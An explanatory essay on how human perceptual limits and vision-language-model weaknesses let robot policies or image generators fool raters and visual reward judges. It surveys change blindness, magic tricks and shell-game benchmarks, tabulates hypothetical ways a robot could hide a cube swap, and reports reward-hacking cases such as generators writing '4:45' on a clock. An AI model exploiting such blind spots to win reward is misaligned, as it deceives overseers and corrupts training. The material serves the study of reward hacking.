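In the standard experiment on change blindness, a photograph of an everyday scene alternates with a copy that differs in one respect. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, showed each image for 240 milliseconds, with a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds between images, so the display flickered. The changes were large. An object might vanish, switch between blue and red, or shift by a few degrees. The ten observers in each experiment knew that something would change, had practised the task and could look wherever they liked for up to a minute.

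Observers still needed a long time to find the changes. Five other people had described each scene beforehand. Changes to things that none of them mentioned, such as a railing behind a group of people, took an average of 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, to find. A few pictures took more than 80 alternations. Changes to things that at least three of the five had mentioned took 4.7 seconds. Without the blank screens, observers found the changes in 0.9 seconds on average, and the object's importance to the scene no longer made a difference.

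Rensink and colleagues gave observers more time to memorize each image by keeping each version on screen for 560 milliseconds without a break, but people found the changes hardly any faster. The flicker didn't make the objects hard to see either, because people found the changed object much faster when a word or two named it beforehand.

The usual explanation is that a change normally produces a small motion signal, which draws attention to its location. A blank screen produces such signals all over the image, which hide the one from the change, so the viewer has to search the scene piece by piece. Rensink and colleagues also proposed that each new image overwrites the viewer's memory of anything they weren't attending to in the last one, so they have nothing to compare the new image with.

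An interruption can make people miss a change without covering it. O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999), in *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'*, briefly scattered a few small, high-contrast shapes over a picture, like mud on a windscreen, and changed another part of the picture at the same moment. People missed large changes that stayed in full view. They can also miss a large change without any interruption if it happens gradually enough.

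In a video of a robot, a cut or an arm sweeping past the lens could have the same effect as the blank screen, and a few blocks falling over at the edge of the table could act as a mudsplash. The contractors who rated the simulated hand in 2017 usually answered in less than half the average time that Rensink's observers needed to notice a change to an unimportant object. The contractors' clips didn't flicker, though, so motion would normally have drawn their attention to a change.

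### The swapped conversation partner

People can also miss changes to something they are attending to. In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (Simons and Levin, 1998), an experimenter with a map asked pedestrians on a university campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian, blocking the pedestrian's view for about a second. The first experimenter walked off behind the door, and one of the carriers, a second experimenter, stayed to continue the conversation. The two experimenters wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 cm and had clearly different voices, but only 7 of 15 pedestrians noticed the swap.

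All seven people who noticed the change were students of roughly the experimenters' age, while those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people look more closely at members of their own group. They repeated the experiment with the same two experimenters dressed as construction workers, and only 4 of 12 students reported the change. Three others said at first that they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked directly about the swap, they claimed to have noticed it but couldn't describe any difference between the two people. One student said she had just seen a construction worker and hadn't taken in anything about the individual.

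Simons and Levin concluded that noticing a change to an object takes more than attention to it. The viewer must also have stored the features that change, and people often store little more than what kind of thing they are looking at. In an earlier experiment with short films, they replaced the only actor at a cut between shots, and a third of the 40 viewers noticed. These samples are small, and the results would surely differ if the second person looked nothing like the first. But they suggest that a rater who sees a gripper holding a cube before an interruption and a similar cube afterwards may well not ask whether it is the same cube.

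### Unexpected events in full view

Inattentional blindness doesn't require a comparison between two moments. For *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) filmed two teams of three players, one in white shirts and one in black, moving around and passing basketballs. Viewers counted one team's passes. In the harder version, they kept separate counts of bounced and aerial passes. Towards the end of the 75-second film, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla costume walked through the game for five seconds. Afterwards the researchers asked viewers increasingly specific questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla, or a woman with an umbrella, walk across the screen.

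Of 192 viewers, 54% noticed the event. It was harder to see in some of the films because they were transparent overlays of separately recorded scenes, as in similar studies from the 1970s. The table shows the results for the ordinary films, and each figure is based on 12 viewers.

| Share who noticed (ordinary films) | Counting white team, one count | Counting black team, one count | Counting white team, two counts | Counting black team, two counts |
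|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with umbrella | 100% | 58% | 83% | 58% |
| Gorilla | 42% | 83% | 50% | 58% |

Over all the films, 64% of viewers keeping one count and 45% of those keeping two noticed the event. The black gorilla was noticed by 58% of people following the black team but only 27% of those following the white team. People therefore seem more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are attending to, or perhaps if it differs from what they are ignoring. Making the event more dramatic helped little. In another version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and 6 of 12 viewers missed it.

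The standard explanation is that people don't consciously perceive what they don't attend to. Looking in the right place doesn't guarantee attention, since the gorilla crossed the path of the balls and players that viewers had to watch to count passes. Simons and Chabris also considered whether people see the event and immediately forget it. Results from an earlier version, in which a woman carried an umbrella, make that unlikely. About a third of viewers noticed her if the film continued until she had left, but only 7% mentioned her when it stopped while she was halfway across, although she was in the last image they saw.

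An older experiment that Simons and Chabris describe is closer to sleight of hand. In 1975, Neisser and Becklen overlaid films of a hand-slapping game and a ball game and had 24 people follow one game at a time. In one trial, the ball players threw the ball away and mimed passes for 20 seconds before the ball came back. None of the viewers spontaneously reported that it had disappeared.

Expertise offers limited protection against missing unexpected objects. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Most of the radiologists (83%) didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. They were doing a familiar and important task, but they were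 looking for something else.

More practice with a particular scene does seem to help, as it did with the cigarette trick. Of the people who watched Barnhart and Goldinger's film of the coin and napkins without preparation, 55% missed the coin's movement. Only 18% missed it if they had first watched three clips in which the coin stayed put, according to lecture notes from the University of Alberta's *The Science of Magic*.

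A rater who has to decide whether a robot picked up a cube will attend to the cube, so inattentional blindness is unlikely to make them miss a drop in open view. They are more likely to miss something they weren't asked to judge, such as the arm knocking a second object off the table, or one step of a long task while they are checking another.

### What people deny noticing

Recent work suggests that people can see something of what they fail to notice. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested 25,000 people online. In their first experiment, people judged which arm of a briefly displayed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side, and 28.6% of people denied noticing anything unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had denied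 noticing anything, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

That is a modest effect. If some of these people knew the answer and the rest guessed, the share who knew, $k$, would satisfy

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = 0.636$$

which gives about 27%. Faint information spread across the whole group would produce the same figure, and the experiment can't distinguish the two, because each person contributes only one unexpected event. A later experiment found that even people who felt confident they had noticed nothing did better than chance as a group.

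Nartker and colleagues also showed some people no extra object at all, to measure how readily people say yes. If $H$ is the share who say yes when something was there and $F$ the share who say yes when nothing was, their bias is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A value of zero means no bias, and a positive value means reluctance to say yes. In one experiment, $H$ was 0.71 and $F$ was 0.073, so $z(H)$ was about 0.55, $z(F)$ about −1.45 and $c$ about 0.45. People needed fairly strong evidence before they would say they had noticed something.

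This challenges the view that perception requires attention, but the practical problem remains, since most people who deny noticing an event still can't say much about it. It does suggest that raters would reveal more if asked a specific question, such as which side of the box the cube ended on, than if asked whether anything looked odd.

### Confidence about noticing

People greatly overestimate how much they would notice. When Levin, Momen and colleagues (2000) asked people whether they would notice particular changes from experiments like these, most said they would, even for changes that hardly anyone detects. Showing people a video of the change as it happens doesn't correct the error. People make the same error about unexpected events. Live Science's *'Invisible Gorilla' Test Shows How Little We Notice* reports that 90% of people predict they would see the gorilla.

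Psychologists call this overconfidence "change blindness blindness". A later paper with that term in its title compared people who were looking for changes with people who weren't. Those who weren't looking missed more changes, especially in complex scenes. Participants predicted that both groups would do equally well, so people seem to think they notice changes automatically.

Human raters who share this belief will trust their first viewing of a clip when they should replay it, and they may give a reward model confident but mistaken labels. Warning raters about one known trick only partly helps. Simons, in *But Did You See the Gorilla*, describes a 2010 sequel in which viewers expected the gorilla and watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events.

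### Following identical objects

In a shell game, a performer hides a pea under one of three cups and shuffles them. The cups look identical, so a spectator can only know which one holds the pea by following that cup from the start. Psychologists study this ability with a task called multiple object tracking.

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical plus signs, one to five of which flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten then moved unpredictably for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. While the signs moved, one briefly turned into a solid square, and the students had to press a key if it was a target. With five targets, they were still right 85.6% of the time.

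They might have done this by moving attention quickly from one target to the next and memorizing each position. In a second experiment, Pylyshyn and Storm chose speeds and distances at which, by their calculations, this strategy could succeed at most about 40% of the time, but people succeeded 87% of the time. The researchers concluded that vision has a few pointers, each of which can stick to an object and move with it without the viewer needing to recognize the object.

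The pointers carry little information. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, people who had successfully tracked a set of targets were poor at remembering which was which. Movement also disrupts awareness of features such as colour and shape, according to the review *Multiple object tracking*. If a robot shuffled six identical boxes, with a cube in one, a screw in another and nothing in the rest, a viewer might know afterwards which two boxes were full but not which one held the cube.

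*Tracking Multiple Items Through Occlusion* (Scholl and Pylyshyn, 1999) tested whether people can also track objects that pass out of sight behind barriers. People tracked them as well as objects that stayed in view, provided that each object disappeared gradually along the barrier's edge and reappeared in the same way. They tracked objects less well when the objects shrank to nothing and later grew back, even though these were out of sight for just as long. The visual system apparently treats an object as still existing when it slides behind an edge, but not when it shrinks to nothing.

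This makes occlusion useful for hiding a swap, because viewers still sense that an object exists while they can't see it. Franconeri, Pylyshyn and Scholl (2012), in *A simple proximity heuristic allows tracking of multiple objects through occlusion*, found that people match objects before and after occlusion using only the distance between where one disappears and where one reappears. If two identical cubes went behind a box and the wrong one came out near where the target had vanished, viewers would tend to accept it as the target.

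### Fixed slots or a shared resource

Researchers disagree about why people can track only a limited number of moving objects. One theory is that vision has a fixed number of pointers, or slots, so people should track about four or five objects and lose any others, more or less regardless of how the objects move. Another is that the objects share a limited resource, so people can track fewer of them when each one needs more of it.

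Pylyshyn and Storm's own results didn't fit the slot account perfectly. Students missed more target flashes and responded more slowly as the number of targets rose from one to five. Pylyshyn and Storm acknowledged that a purely parallel process wouldn't produce this pattern unless it had limited resources to divide among the targets.

Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, varied the speed. People could follow up to eight objects when they moved slowly, but only one when they moved fast enough. Suppose the resource has total size $R$ and following one object at speed $v$ requires an amount $d(v)$. The largest number that a person can track is then

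$$n_{\max} = \frac{R}{d(v)}$$

so a drop from eight objects to one means that each fast object requires about eight times as much as a slow one. Someone who believes in slots can answer that fast objects slip away from their pointers, which explains the low number. The high number is harder to explain, because eight objects need more than four or five slots.

In a third account, which has neither limit, vision can follow any number of objects at once, but the neural activity that marks one object suppresses activity for its neighbours. Tracking therefore fails when objects come too close together, and speed matters because fast objects pass near each other more often. Pylyshyn and Storm kept their objects at least 0.75 degrees apart, so their experiment didn't test closer spacing.

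All three accounts imply that a single object is easy to follow under ordinary conditions. With one target among ten, no student in the original experiment missed more than 8% of the flashes. A robot that slowly moved one cup among three would therefore confuse hardly anyone who was trying to follow the cup. To fool them, the robot would need very fast movements, cups that nearly touch, or a swap that the viewer couldn't see.

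### A card trick that combines two limits

In *Don't be fooled! Attentional responses to social cues* (Kuhn, Teszka and colleagues, 2016), a magician performed a card trick in which a chosen card seemed to disappear. Partway through, the magician made eye contact with the viewer and asked a question while the backs of the cards changed from blue to red. According to the University of Alberta notes, only 30% of viewers noticed the new colour, though it was fully visible.

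Two limits seem to work together here. The red backs look normal, so a viewer can notice the change only by comparing them with the blue ones, as in the flicker experiments. The question and the eye contact also take up attention at the moment of the change, much as counting passes does in the gorilla film.

Some viewers were told to keep their attention on the cards. They spent less time looking at the magician's face but were no better at detecting the change, and where people looked made no difference to whether they noticed it. Viewers knew where to look but not what might change, so the instruction helped much less than the cues in Rensink and colleagues' experiment. Asking human raters to "watch the gripper" may help just as little unless they also know what to check.

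### Which physical conditions cause which failure

Each failure depends on conditions that a robot could create by accident. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Condition | What people tend to miss | Example on a robot's table |
|---|---|---|
| A brief interruption of the view | A difference between before and after | The forearm passes the lens, and a different cube is in the gripper afterwards |
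| A sudden disturbance elsewhere | A change in full view | Blocks topple at one side while a cube shifts at the other |
| A competing task | An unexpected event in full view | The rater counts stacked cubes and misses a cup falling off the table |
| Crowding and identical appearance | Which object is the target | The arm pushes the target through a cluster of matching cubes |
| High speed | Which object is the target, even with few to follow | The same cubes slide past each other quickly |
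| Occlusion | Events behind the barrier, and possibly which object comes out | Two matching cubes go behind a box and the nearer one reappears |

In most of these cases, the recording still contains the evidence. A rater can recover what happened by pausing the video, comparing the images before and after the interruption, or following one cube frame by frame, and so could any judge without human limits on attention and memory. Occlusion is the exception, and if the hidden objects are also identical, even a perfect observer may be unable to tell which one came out.

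## Whether machine judges miss the same things as people

A trick that fools people may not fool a different kind of observer. In 2021, Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed three sleights for six Eurasian jays, as they describe in *Exploring the perceptual inabilities of Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) using magic effects*. Two of the sleights, palming and the French drop, rely on what an observer expects hands to do. In the third, the fast pass, the magician moves the object from one hand to the other too quickly for the audience to see. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation that all three tricks fooled a comparison group of 80 people, but only the fast pass fooled the jays.

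The fast pass was the one trick Garcia-Pelegrin had expected to fail on the jays. According to Scientific American, people are briefly blind when their eyes jump from one place to another, and a skilled magician can throw an object during the jump. Birds see much faster movement than people do and depend less on such jumps. The jays still made the same mistake as the people, but possibly for a different reason.

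In a later experiment, the French drop fooled squirrel monkeys 93% of the time and marmosets, whose thumbs aren't opposable, 6% of the time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Sleight of hand magic trick only fools monkeys with opposable thumbs*. The university says an animal may need roughly the same anatomy as the magician to anticipate the magician's movements. But the marmosets may not have seen through the trick. They stuck with the hand that first held the treat, which is the right answer in a French drop.

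Among people, experience also affects who is fooled. In *Investigating expert performance when observing magic effects*, most non-magicians chose the wrong hand after a French drop, while most magicians chose the correct one. A machine judge has neither hands nor human eyes, but it could have picked up human expectations from the large amount of human video and text it was trained on.

### A network that followed coins

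Zaghi-Lara, Gea and colleagues made an early comparison between people and machines in *Playing magic tricks to deep neural networks untangles human deception* (2019). They filmed a magician doing short coin tricks and trained DeepLabCut, a program for tracking body parts in video, to mark where the coins were. A person labelled the coins in about 5% of the frames. When a coin was out of sight, she clicked where she thought it was.

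In two tricks, the magician pretended to put a coin in one hand while secretly throwing or dropping it elsewhere. The network placed the coin in the closed fist, as a human spectator would. Three other tricks should have fooled only people. In one, the magician put down a fourth coin in full view while the audience's attention was elsewhere, and the network marked it as soon as it appeared. The network processes the whole of every frame, so it can't be distracted in this way.

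The magician also did one of the throws badly on purpose. A person can see the coin fly from one hand to the other, but the network, which had learned to recognize circles, missed it because the coin was edge-on and looked like a rod.

The two shared mistakes are weaker evidence than they appear, because the network learned to put the coin in the fist from the person who labelled the frames. The reward model for the 2017 hand learned its raters' mistakes in the same way. The researchers also trained the network on frames from the same videos they later ran it on, and they decided for themselves which tricks would fool people. The study is useful mainly as an illustration that a person and a network can each miss something the other detects.

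### Shell games

Liu and Lee published a much more direct test in March 2026, in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* Their benchmark, VET-Bench, has 50 computer-generated videos of a ball under one of three identical cups and 50 of a playing card among three face-down cards. Each video lasts about 12 seconds and contains five swaps, and the model must identify where the target ends up. Every existing VLM they tested scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, including Gemini 3 Pro at 34%. Liu and Lee don't report a human score, but people can easily follow one object among identical ones under ordinary conditions.

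Some models described the shuffle only vaguely and then guessed. The Gemini 3 models wrote out a list of swaps and reasoned correctly from it, but many of the swaps on the list hadn't happened. Most models were nearly perfect when there were no swaps, but a single swap lowered their scores substantially.

Scores on an older benchmark, the Perception Test, had hidden this weakness. Gemini 3 Pro scored 80% on its cup-game clips, but Liu and Lee found that in many of them the cups were transparent or looked different from one another, so a model could find the right cup from a single frame. Only 65 of the 189 clips had three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on those.

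### The sampling condition

A model that receives separate frames can only follow identical objects if the frames are close enough together. Let $d$ be the furthest that any object moves between one frame and the next, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest distance between any two objects. Liu and Lee require

$$2d < \Delta$$

A cup must be within distance $d$ of its old position in the next frame. If two cups were both that close to that position, they would be at most $2d$ apart, which the condition rules out, so only one can be the right cup. If the condition fails, two cups may fit equally well, and even a perfect observer of those frames may have to guess.

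Suppose a robot slides identical cups around at 2 cm per step, and the judge receives a frame every tenth step. Then $d$ is 20 cm, and the cups would have to stay more than 40 cm apart for the judge to tell which is which. A person watching the full video wouldn't need that spacing. For a judge with few frames, an ordinary shuffle can work like the fast pass, because the crucial movement happens between frames.

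Each swap in VET-Bench lasts two seconds, and Liu and Lee say that one frame per second is enough to follow it. That rate seems slightly too low. Two cups that start a distance $L$ apart and change places in two seconds must each move a distance $d$ of at least $L/2$ between one frame and the next, which breaks the condition that $2d$ be less than $L$. Sparse sampling may therefore explain some of the low scores, but it can't explain all of them, because Liu and Lee also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 500 cup videos at eight frames per second, and it still performed at chance after 60 passes through the data.

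### What the complexity result explains

Liu and Lee also ask whether this kind of model could solve the task even in principle. If the sampling condition holds, each pair of neighbouring frames determines a permutation $\pi_t$, which records which object went where. The answer for the whole video comes from applying these permutations in order:

$$\pi = \pi_{T-1} \circ \cdots \circ \pi_1 \circ \pi_0$$

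With five or more objects, this problem is complete for a complexity class called NC¹, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. The proof converts any list of swaps among five objects into a video, so a model that could always track the objects could also solve a problem already known to be that hard. Circuits for NC¹ problems get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. VLMs are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers, and theorists have shown that such networks are limited to a class called TC⁰, in which circuit depth stays constant. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ is the smaller class, but this is unproven. If they are right, no transformer that answers immediately can track five identical objects through videos of every length.

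The theorem does little to explain the scores, because it applies only to videos of unlimited length with at least five objects, and these videos had three objects and five swaps. Models also failed with two objects, where they only had to know whether the number of swaps was odd or even. They more likely failed because the task is hard to learn from final answers alone. One missed swap can change the answer, so a model that follows four swaps out of five may earn no more credit than one that guesses.

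The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that writes down intermediate steps. Liu and Lee used Molmo2, an open model that can already output an object's coordinates over time but normally doesn't when asked a question. They fine-tuned it on 300 text-only examples in which a list of positions at half-second intervals came before the answer. The training took three minutes and raised accuracy from near chance to 91%. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the written path jumped from one identical object to another.

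### Newer models on the same task

The result from March is already out of date for the strongest models. In *Ask About the Right Moment* (October 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 answered correctly on all 56 videos of a card shuffle made with the VET-Bench generator. The researchers had never released these videos, so GPT-6.1 couldn't have seen them in training. Its error rate on videos of this kind is probably no more than about 5%, given that it made no mistakes on the 56.

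*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (November 2026) describes another design that works, a model that carries information forward as it goes through the input. Its training loss fell abruptly within a few hundred steps, and it could then follow games of 50 swaps although it had trained on at most 30. An ordinary VLM trained on the same games improved only slowly.

A model that succeeds on clean, computer-generated shuffles may still track objects poorly in robot videos. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, missed most of the lost progress in Liang, Lin and colleagues' videos of real robots. In a shell game, the question specifies which object to follow, the cups never disappear, and nothing else in the scene changes. A model judging robot videos has to work out what has changed, often with an arm in the way.

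### Magic videos with and without narration

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 402 videos of real magic tricks for *MagicBench* and asked models to explain how each was done. Another model graded the explanations against a list of physical facts that experts had taken from tutorials. The videos fall into four groups, in which the magician tells a direct lie about what is happening, draws attention elsewhere by talking, chatters about something irrelevant, or says nothing. The models received the magician's words as a transcript.

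The table lists each model's scores out of 100, first with only the frames and then with both the frames and the transcript.

| Model | Lie | Misdirection | Chatter | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0 → 43.4 | 38.1 → 43.3 | 34.5 → 33.6 | 28.2 → 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.3 → 42.1 | 46.3 → 45.8 | 46.3 → 38.4 | 50.7 → 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 32.4 → 48.7 | 34.5 → 40.3 | 35.7 → 32.3 | 30.6 → 22.7 |

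False narration raised the scores of two of the three models and lowered Gemini's, although Huang and colleagues say that it helped all three. To find out why it might help, they ran a test on 50 of the videos with lies. Giving GPT-4o only the name of the object, such as "coin", raised its score from 33.0 to 44.2, as much as the full lie did. A general cue such as "look here" made almost no difference. The name seems to direct the model to the right part of the image, which helps more than the lie hurts. A robot judge always gets a similar cue, since the instruction names the cube.

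All three models did worse in the silence condition, but its name is misleading because the models had no sound when they received only frames either. In the silence condition, the prompt also told them to compare the images with an audio transcript, which was empty. A judge that never expects a transcript wouldn't have this problem.

In an audit of 60 videos, the sampled frames included the secret action 98.3% of the time, so the models usually had the evidence. When the researchers enlarged the crucial region in 20 videos where a model had done especially badly, its score rose from 11.3 to 63.2. This suggests the models had more trouble finding the relevant detail than understanding it.

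MagicBench tested three old models, from 2024 and 2025, and has no human scores for comparison. Few human spectators could explain these tricks either. The prompt asked for a hidden method, but a model that scores a robot usually gets no hint that there is one. A model may also be able to explain a French drop from descriptions in books without detecting it in the images. The results therefore can't show how often a trick would cause a judge to get the outcome wrong when the prompt doesn't mention a hidden method.

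### An added star on a chest image

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) adapts the experiment in which radiologists missed a gorilla. Shin made 48 pictures by adding a yellow star or a translucent disc to the left or right side of each of 12 chest images. Shin then asked four models either to count pairs of ribs or to describe everything in the picture, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

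When counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star or the disc. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the star in 50% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54%. With the open instruction, the four models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases, so they were able to detect it. Shin defines the gap for a model $m$ and a picture $i$ as

$$IG_{m,i} = R^{\text{open}}_{m,i} - R^{\text{task}}_{m,i}$$

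where each $R$ is 1 if the model reported the object under that instruction and 0 if it didn't. Only pictures on which the model succeeded with the open instruction count towards the average, so that poor eyesight, so to speak, doesn't look like a narrow focus.

The experiment is small and has some flaws. Two of the 12 images were duplicates and two weren't X-rays, though the pattern was the same without them. GPT-4o also reported an artificial object in 36% of unaltered images when given the open instruction.

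A more basic difficulty is that only the people were asked about what they might have missed. Simons and Chabris asked their viewers whether they had seen a gorilla, and many still said no. Shin's models counted the ribs as instructed, but nobody then asked them about a star, and they might have said yes. In both cases, a narrow task left unexpected things unreported. In people, this happens because attention is limited. Shin argues that models, which don't have the same limit, omit things because the instruction narrows what they write.

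Other results in the paper support that explanation. In written descriptions of scans, a single narrow question about a lung nodule made answers very short and nearly eliminated mentions of a second, dangerous finding. Some models mentioned it again when more questions made their answers longer. Among newer models tested on these written cases, GPT-5 omitted the dangerous finding every time when told to focus on the nodule, and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly every time, but Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in at least 83% of cases.

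A visual reward model that returns only a number has an even narrower output than any of these answers. If its instruction concerns a cube, it may have no way to report that the arm broke a cup. This limitation doesn't help a robot hide what happened to the cube, because that is what the judge assesses.

### Camera movement and evidence spread over frames

Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, looked for things that people see easily and models don't. In one test, the camera moved across a still scene in one of six ways, such as panning left or zooming in. People named the movement correctly 98% of the time, while eight models scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Guessing would give 16.7%.

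A judge with this weakness could mistake camera motion for object motion. Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, and when the arm tilts, a motionless cube on the table moves across the picture. Nobody seems to have tested whether a robot can get undeserved reward this way.

A second test cut each frame into strips and showed about a fifth of them at a time, so that four successive images together contained most of the picture. People could still answer nearly all the questions they could answer with the full video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74% to 8%. When the researchers arranged the same partial images side by side in a single picture, models regained most of the lost accuracy, so the models had the information but couldn't combine it across frames. A robot's arm hides different parts of a table at different moments, so a judge has to combine frames to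 work out where an object could have gone.

Sethuraman and colleagues then looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, to see whether the missed information was never encoded or was encoded but not used. They trained simple classifiers to read the camera's movement from the model's internal activity. With four possible movements, the classifiers were right about 39% of the time at best, so the activity held little information about the movement. In the strip test, they traced the failure to the first part of the network, where image patches from different frame groups can't exchange information. Neither failure is a limit of attention in the human sense, and prompting the model to watch more carefully couldn't restore information it never encoded.

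Other failures come from expectations. The researchers removed an important action from a video and asked for a summary. In 78% of cases, people described only what they had seen, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 38%. In the rest, it tended to describe the missing action as if it had happened. Spectators of the French drop make much the same mistake when they assume an ordinary transfer. The error also resembles the hallucinated success that Schroeder and colleagues found in general-purpose judges.

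Models can also accept false claims about a video. When a prompt said that a video expert had observed something that hadn't happened, people rejected the claim 89.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9%. The ten other models rejected it less than half the time. This is compatible with the gains from false narration in *MagicBench*, since narration can help a model locate the coin while misleading it about what happened to it.

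These models are also older than the ones that solve shell games, and the human scores come from five people who each judged a subset of the videos. The closest test from the second half of 2026 is *What's the Catch?* (2026), in which models had to detect whether two frames in a sequence had changed places. The models scored close to chance and did little better when the two frames looked very different.

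That is a test of order, not of change blindness. No one appears to have run the flicker experiment on VLMs. A blank frame might well make no difference to a model that receives separate images, because there is no continuous motion signal for the blank to hide. The model would still have to compare the images correctly.

### The number of frames

Giving a judge more frames could reduce what it misses. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models and 6,701 questions about people in film clips, mostly five seconds long. Accuracy rose between one frame and eight for two of the models, levelled off by 8 to 16 frames, and hardly changed between 32 and 64. The third model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 57.8% with one frame and 57.6% with 32.

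One kind of question did need several frames, although this isn't visible in the average. When asked which action a person had changed from and to, InternVL3.5-8B scored 40.2% with one frame and 63.4% with eight. Extra frames didn't close the remaining gap with people. On the questions that people also answered, GPT-5.2 scored 67.6% overall and people scored 91.0%. Most of the open models tended to attribute one person's action to someone else.

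Despite these results, eight frames may be too few to catch sleight of hand. Faure and colleagues took their answers from labels made once per second, and in the questions about changes, each action had to last at least two seconds. Eight frames in a five-second clip will usually capture something that slow. But if a cube falls in a third of a second, the whole fall could easily happen between two frames. More frames would then supply the missing evidence, though the model might still fail to use it.

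*ActionLens* also included questions about which of two people was watching someone. GPT-5.2 answered 47.2% of them correctly, compared with 89.6% for people and 25% for guessing. A trick that depends on the performer's gaze would probably have little effect on such a model, although gaze seems to matter less to human audiences than magicians think.

### Comparison by limit

The table shows separately whether machines make the same mistake as people and whether they make it for the same reason. Only the shell-game entry includes results from models released in the second half of 2026, so some of the other weaknesses may already be smaller in the newest models.

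| Limit | In machine judges | Cause compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Events hidden behind an object | Shared | Same: the view contains no direct evidence |
| Very fast events | Shared if the judge receives few frames | Different: gaps between frames, where people have eye movements and limited attention |
| Assuming that an expected event happened | Shared, and worse in Gemini 2.5 Pro | Possibly similar: both rely on what usually happens |
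| Following one of several identical objects | Worse in models tested in early 2026, absent in GPT-6.1 on simple card shuffles | Different: people lose objects that are fast or crowded, while the older models failed after one slow swap |
| Unexpected objects during another task | Shared in some models, at least as a failure to report | Probably different: a narrow answer, where people have limited attention |
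| Changes masked by an interruption | Untested | Unknown |
| Attention drawn away by a gesture or another event | Absent in the 2019 coin network, largely untested in VLMs | Unknown |
| Recognizing camera movement | Worse in the models tested | Different: one open model hardly encodes it |
| Combining partial views over time | Worse in the models tested | Different: in one open model, the first stage doesn't connect the frames |

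## Documented cases of tampering, and how many steps training can discover

A weakness in a visual reward model affects training only if the policy comes across behaviour that exploits it, and the likelihood of that depends largely on how many coordinated steps the exploit needs. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "multi-step reward hacking" only for cases in which at least two steps were necessary for the high reward and no single step would have been enough. By that standard, the simulated hand of 2017 needed one step, because a single misleading pose earned the reward, while the drop behind a box would need several.

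Nearly all the documented visual cases are single-step. Few are tampering in the strict sense, because the camera and the judge usually kept working as intended.

### Writing in place of objects

Image generators offer the simplest cases, because the judge scores only a finished picture, so there is no earlier event to hide. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, a network that turns random noise into a picture through many small corrections. LLaVA, an early VLM, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. After training, the pictures matched prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" much more closely.

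When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to draw writing that loosely resembled the number. This fooled LLaVA, according to the project page for *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. A person would see that the picture shows the wrong number of animals, so it is a misgraded failure. But the writing also gives the judge false evidence of success, which a robot arm that opens the wrong drawer does not, even if the judge overrates it.

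A similar exploit appeared without any training in *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025). A search program adjusted a picture of a clock as it formed so that a VLM would answer yes to the question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The program wrote "4:45" on the clock face and left the hands wrong. Unlike most robot policies, it could calculate how a small change to the picture would change the VLM's answer. A longer prompt that ruled out particular cheats stopped working well once it contained about four conditions. Asking separate questions about the hour, minute and second hands was more reliable.

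### Distorted pictures and videos that hardly move

Newer reward models miss other kinds of errors. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with four rewards: a prediction of which pictures people would prefer, a score from an object detector, a score from a VLM that had learned to compare pictures with prompts, and a combination of the first two. Training on each of them produced badly distorted pictures, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. The researchers found the distortions by inspecting the pictures and by tracking scores that weren't part of the reward.

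They then collected 202 pairs, each with a clean and a distorted picture for the same prompt, and tested whether judges scored the clean one higher. With ties counted as half, the human-preference model was right 53% of the time. The object detector was right 58% of the time, but it gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the pairs. The best existing judge reached 68%. A distortion can therefore spread without raising the score. If it barely lowers the score, the generator can start producing it while training rewards something else, such as brighter colours.

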